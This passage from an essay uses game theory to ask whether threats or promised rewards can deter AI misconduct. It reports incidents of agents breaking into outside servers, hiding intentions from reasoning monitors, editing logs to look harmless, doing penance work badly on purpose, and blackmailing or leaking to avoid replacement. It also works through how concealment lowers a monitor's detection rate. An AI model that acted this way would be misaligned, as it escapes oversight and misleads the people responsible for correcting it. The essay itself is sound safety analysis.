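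A developer could similarly move an offending system to duller work that is just as profitable. This would stop working once the system's main job became much more valuable than anything else it could do, which is quite likely with a good system.

Sanctions that benefit the punisher make its threat more credible, but they also give it a reason to find offences, which weakens its assurance that it won't punish good behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma both players see what happened, so the humans can't invent a defection in order to earn 3 instead of 2. A developer with a monitor can come close to inventing one by making the monitor more sensitive. Suppose the developer raises the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.3 because it wants the extra work. The threat then deters only misconduct worth up to 0.6 × 15 = 9, so the system, which stands to gain 10, misbehaves.

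The obvious remedy is to separate those who benefit from the punishment from those who run the monitor. A public body could receive the work and have the right to refuse an early release, while an outside auditor decides whether there was an offence. If the public body can't refuse, the developer and the system can agree to an early release between themselves, and the punishment is no longer protected against renegotiation.

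### What the theory requires of an AI system

Everything above depends on repeated dealings, so a penance, like a long suspension or a concern for reputation, can't deter a system that expects to escape human control or is about to be retired.

Penance can't always deter even a patient system, because there is a limit to how much it can take away. At δ = 0.9, a future of cooperation starting in the next period is worth 18 to the system today. The system can always refuse every demand and get 0, so it won't accept a punishment that takes away more than 18. If a single act of misconduct would gain it more than that, no penance will deter it. Humans could give the system more to lose by making cooperation more rewarding. But if human leverage declines as Mohseni expects, the gains from misconduct will grow faster than the value of staying on good terms.

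Conduct also has to be observable. Farrell and Maskin assume that players see each other's actions, and even the probabilities a player uses when choosing at random. They thought the second assumption harmless, but Safronov and Strulovici say there are counterexamples. Monitors of AI systems fall well short of either standard. With the monitor in the running example, the δ needed for deterrence rises from 0.33 to about 0.43. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that with a little noise, players might prefer a slightly worse arrangement with no punishment.

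The models have only two players. Ray, Farrell and Maskin, and Baliga and Evans all warn that with more players, smaller groups could make side deals. With AI there will nearly always be more than two parties, including the developer, its customers, a regulator, and perhaps many copies of the system. A penance that benefits the developer may hurt its customers, and they may offer the developer more to end the penance than it gains from continuing it.

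Finally, a suspension needs nothing from the offender, but extra work needs its cooperation when it has most reason to withhold it. A system can in effect refuse the penance by doing the work badly on purpose, and humans may not notice. Baliga and Evans consider an offender who refuses to pay because the punishment seems unfair, even though refusing lowers its own payoff. They doubt that it is unfair to punish somebody for breaking an agreement he entered voluntarily. So far, no AI system has entered such an agreement, and only experiments can settle whether one would accept a penalty on the terms that the arithmetic predicts.

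## How AI systems respond to the threat of sanctions

All the calculations so far assume that an AI system will give up a gain of 10 because it expects to lose 40. This assumption could fail if the system does not care about the loss, or if it cares but responds by hiding or resisting instead of complying. Researchers have seen models hide and resist, but there is very little evidence that threats make them behave well.

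### Does the system have anything to lose?

A scientist who loosens a check so that a failed simulation looks finished knows she is risking her career. An AI agent doing the same job may be able to predict that the change will hide a problem, but DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that predicting a consequence isn't the same as bearing it. Engineers can retrain the agent, take away its tools or shut it down, but none of this gives it a personal stake in what happens next. On this view, most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and a language model often keeps nothing from one call to the next unless developers build in some continuity.

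AI systems can also care about the future to different degrees. Suppose the system in the running example gives a later loss only a fraction w of the weight it gives to a gain now. With the usual monitor, the threat deters it if w × 32 is at least 10, so w must be at least about 0.31. If the misconduct is worth 30, w must be at least about 0.94.

Developers could try to build systems that care more about their own future. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority. Punishment could then deter it only if humans could punish it reliably and without giving it new reasons to escape control, which would be hard. DeBardeleben would rather ensure that the process proposing an action is never the only one approving and auditing it.

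*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence depends on. But it also describes this AI as self-preserving, so the AI does have something to lose. The paper's stronger argument is that humans might not be able to take that away. Once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even force may stop working. This is an extreme version of the loss of leverage that Mohseni expects.

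If both doubts are justified, humans can deter only AI systems that care about future losses and can still be punished. The developers who worry most about escape have good reason not to build such systems on purpose.

### Threatening the task instead

A system with no interest in its own future may still pursue a task very persistently. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents of AI misconduct that came to light between February and September 2026. In four of them, Anthropic's models reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and in each case a single instance had worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Threatening the task might therefore work better than threatening the system's future. For example, humans could end the run and count it as a failure whenever a monitor flags misconduct.

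The threat of ending a run for misconduct deters a system least when the task is hardest to finish honestly. Suppose finishing is worth V to the system, and misconduct gives it a 70% chance of finishing if it isn't caught. The monitor catches 90% of offenders and ends their runs, so misconduct is worth 0.1 × 0.7V = 0.07V. The monitor also wrongly ends 10% of honest runs, so if the system otherwise has a chance h of finishing honestly, honest work is worth 0.9hV. The system therefore behaves only if h is above about 8%. If it has no honest way to finish, it loses nothing by being caught, so it will misbehave unless the monitor catches every offender.

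In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the discussion on a message board the agents had set up was about those 198. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to the sociologist Robert Merton's account of people who pursue a goal, find the legitimate means blocked, and devise their own. They recommend giving systems a permitted alternative, such as a reward for reporting that a task can't be done. In the example, a reward worth 0.1V would be enough, because after allowing for false alarms it is worth 0.09V to an honest system, which is more than the 0.07V the system can expect from misconduct.

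In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, some agents misbehaved when faulty instructions left them with no permitted solution, but others misbehaved in the same way with correct instructions. The lack of a permitted solution therefore doesn't fully explain the misbehavior.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in the 18 incidents that corresponds to classical deterrence, in which an offender expects a sanction and holds back. The closest match was what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend rather than by stopping. Bruce Jacobs used the idea in a 1996 study of crack dealers.

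The best evidence of how AI systems respond to sanctions comes from training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised models in training for "bad thoughts" in this visible reasoning. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the models learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave. Similarly, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that letting the grading process see a model's reasoning in several training runs had "substantially damaged" its ability to monitor one line of models.

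The running example shows how a threat could have the same result. Suppose a system can hide its misconduct well enough to cut the monitor's detection rate from 0.9 to 0.3:

| What the system does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Misbehaves openly | 10 − 0.9 × 40 = −26 |
| Misbehaves and hides it | 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2 |
| Complies | −0.1 × 40 = −4 |

The threat stops open misconduct, but the system does best by misbehaving in secret. Humans who see fewer offences might conclude that the threat is working. They could restore deterrence by raising L to 50, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. But if hiding brought the detection rate down to the false alarm rate of 0.1, no punishment would be large enough to deter it.

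Training penalties and threats may not work in the same way. A training penalty alters the model's weights whether or not the model expects anything. A threat, if it works at all, works on a finished model that understands it. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that the experiments establish the effect of training but not that machines and criminals hide for the same reason. Either way, the practical lesson for people who design punishments is to keep the signal they penalise separate from the signal they monitor. If visible reasoning triggers the punishment, the developer shouldn't also train the model to produce reasoning that looks innocent.

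In some of the 18 incidents, AI systems also concealed their behavior when no punishment had been announced. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. It was monitoring only 20% of the samples and took six weeks to notice the problem. After a human challenged an agent in one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

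These incidents can't show whether AI systems respond to threats. Lemieux and Abouzeid chose them from what developers, governments and victims had disclosed, so the incidents wouldn't include a system that a threat had deterred. The record also has almost no information on how often systems had the chance to misbehave, except in the institute's report, which found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

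Two of Anthropic's follow-up experiments bear more directly on how models respond to sanctions. In one, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A system that feared the consequences of confessing would be expected to do the same, but Lemieux and Abouzeid think the direction of the effect is ambiguous, and a model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorised, even though it had not been threatened.

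A threat in a prompt is hard to interpret because it conveys both a prohibition and a penalty. If a model complies with "Don't copy these files, or we will suspend you," it may be responding only to the prohibition. An experiment on deterrence would need to compare that instruction with "Don't copy these files" alone, and then vary the size and likelihood of the penalty. If the wording affects compliance but the size and likelihood of the penalty don't, the system is following instructions and the arithmetic of deterrence doesn't apply to it.

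### Models that faced replacement

In 2025 Anthropic and others tested how models behave when they learn that humans are about to replace them. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor wouldn't share its values. It strongly preferred to do this ethically, but when the scenario left it no ethical options, its aversion to being shut down led to what Anthropic called "concerning misaligned behaviors". A wider study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies. Some blackmailed people or leaked information when they faced replacement.

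These results show that some models can act as though replacement were a loss, which is evidence against the strongest version of DeBardeleben's view. They don't measure how often models would act this way in ordinary use, because the scenarios were invented and researchers refine such scenarios against particular models.

These results aren't evidence that threats deter, however. Humans were going to replace the models regardless of how they behaved, so the models had as little to lose by misbehaving as a system facing certain deletion. A threat of suspension for misconduct would be conditional, and a system assured of safety if it behaved well might respond differently. Claude Opus 4's preference for ethical means gives this some support, since the model misbehaved when it had no acceptable alternative.

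### Does it matter whether the loss is permanent?

Anthropic responded partly by making retirement less final. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The announcement gave four reasons:

- Models that expect replacement may behave dangerously to avoid it.
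- Some users value particular models, even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences about their retirement, which Anthropic called the most speculative of the four.

Anthropic promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who would miss it.

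The first of these reasons also applies to sanctions, although retirement isn't one. Suppose a system would lose 80 units of utility if humans deleted it and 40 if they retired it but kept its weights. Misbehaving would give it a 20% chance of preventing either outcome, but it would lose 10 units by trying. The expected benefit of trying to prevent deletion is 0.2 × 80 = 16 units, so the system tries. For retirement, the expected benefit is only 8 units, so it doesn't.

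A pledge to preserve a model's weights works only if the model cares whether they survive. A model that wants to go on working gains little from a file that nobody runs, and one that wants future AI to share its values gains nothing, because its successor will be the same either way. The essay *Model weight preservation* similarly calls Anthropic's pledge a good precedent but doubtful as a direct intervention. Anthropic's announcement doesn't compare how models behave when they expect deletion and when they expect storage. Researchers could test this fairly simply by running the same scenario several times and changing only what will happen to the weights.

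Since then, Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also describes giving the model a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to share its thoughts. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for every later model. Its *Model deprecations* page says that requests to a retired model fail, so for most models retirement resembles an indefinite suspension.

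No other developer seems to have made a pledge like Anthropic's to preserve model weights. When Anthropic announced it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that its steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve weights, but only after a shutdown order. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It dropped the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Users' attachment kept the model available for six more months, so a system that wanted to avoid retirement might learn that being popular helps more than being well behaved.

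Like other commitments, Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights could become harmful to keep. *On model weight preservation*, a commentary on the pledge, imagines that Anthropic discovers, some time after release, that a model can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because somebody could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. The commentary concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and therefore shouldn't have made it. It also objects to shaping policy around what might anger an AI, arguing that humans should never have deployed an AI they need to placate.

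An escape clause for dangerous models would address the point about weapons. One reader of the commentary suggested storing such a model offline under maximum security, perhaps until a fixed deletion date, which might also address it. But an escape clause withdraws the assurance from the systems that humans most want to reassure, and it gives them the same reason to hide their abilities as the halt in Mohseni's model does.

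Developers can also reduce resistance by training models to be less averse to retirement, and Anthropic says this is part of its approach. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones significantly less so. The essay is unfinished, and Starlight wrote it on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, which hadn't reviewed it. Starlight isn't entirely happy about the change and suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

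The less a model minds shutdown, for whatever reason, the less a threat of shutdown deters it. If training reduced the system's loss from suspension from 40 to 10, the threat would deter only misconduct worth up to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the system would go ahead with misconduct that gains it 10. Developers therefore can't have a system that is both indifferent to being switched off and easy to deter by threatening to switch it off. Most would probably choose indifference, and they would be right to if they doubt that they can keep the system contained.

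### Promising a reward instead

Humans could offer a system benefits for behaving well. Kokotajlo (2024), in a short proposal, suggested that humans credibly promise to treat certain advanced AIs more like employees and less like property. If the AIs turned out to be misaligned, this would give them an alternative to becoming humanity's adversaries. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a more specific deal in which a misaligned AI is safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans pay it afterwards if they can verify that it kept its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably.

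The condition for a reward to work is the same as for a threat. Suppose humans pay the system R for each period in which the monitor doesn't fire. A compliant system expects 0.9R and an offender expects 10 + 0.1R, so the system complies if

0.8 × R ≥ 10

and R has to be at least 12.5. But a compliant system now expects to gain 11.25 per period, whereas under the threat it expected to lose 4 to false alarms. It therefore has much less reason to escape the arrangement, which makes rewards attractive for systems that might resist.

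The drawback is that humans have to provide the reward whenever the system behaves. If they lose as much by providing it as the system gains, they lose an average of 11.25 per period to prevent an offence that does 10 in harm. So the deal makes sense only if the offence would be much worse than that, or if the system values something that humans can provide at little loss to themselves. Anthropic's pledge to keep model weights requires little sacrifice, but it isn't a reward in this sense, because it covers well-behaved and misbehaving models alike.

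A promise of reward also has to be believable. Once the system has done the work, humans would rather keep the money, just as they would rather not carry out a punishment that would also hurt them. If a guaranteed reward of 12.5 would be enough, the reward has to be 25 when the system thinks there is a 50% chance that they will pay, and 125 when it thinks there is a 10% chance. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* uses this reasoning to argue that an AI unsure whether humans will follow through needs more generous terms. It focuses on early misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help humans stop stronger ones later.

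People routinely lie to AI systems in order to test them, as *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI* points out, so the systems have good reason to doubt human threats as well as promises. This doubt weakens a threat when a system believes that an opportunity for misconduct is real but that humans are lying about the consequences. If the system instead suspects that the whole situation is a test, it should discount the gain from misconduct as much as the punishment, which leaves the comparison between them unchanged.

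Critics object that such deals invite blackmail. The reward has to grow with g, the amount the system could gain by misbehaving, from 12.5 when g is 10 to 37.5 when g is 30. A system whose g is 10 can therefore get 25 more by convincing humans that its g is 30. Systems that are good at manipulation would do best, and a researcher who negotiates alone might make concessions that nobody else would have agreed to.

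The obvious safeguard is to fix the reward in advance, offer it to every system on the same terms and refuse to raise it on demand. But a fixed reward of 12.5 deters only misconduct worth up to 10, so humans would still need a threat to deter anything worth more. Combining loss of the reward with suspension deters misconduct worth up to 0.8 × (12.5 + 40) = 42, provided that the system believes both the promise and the threat and can't hide what it has done.
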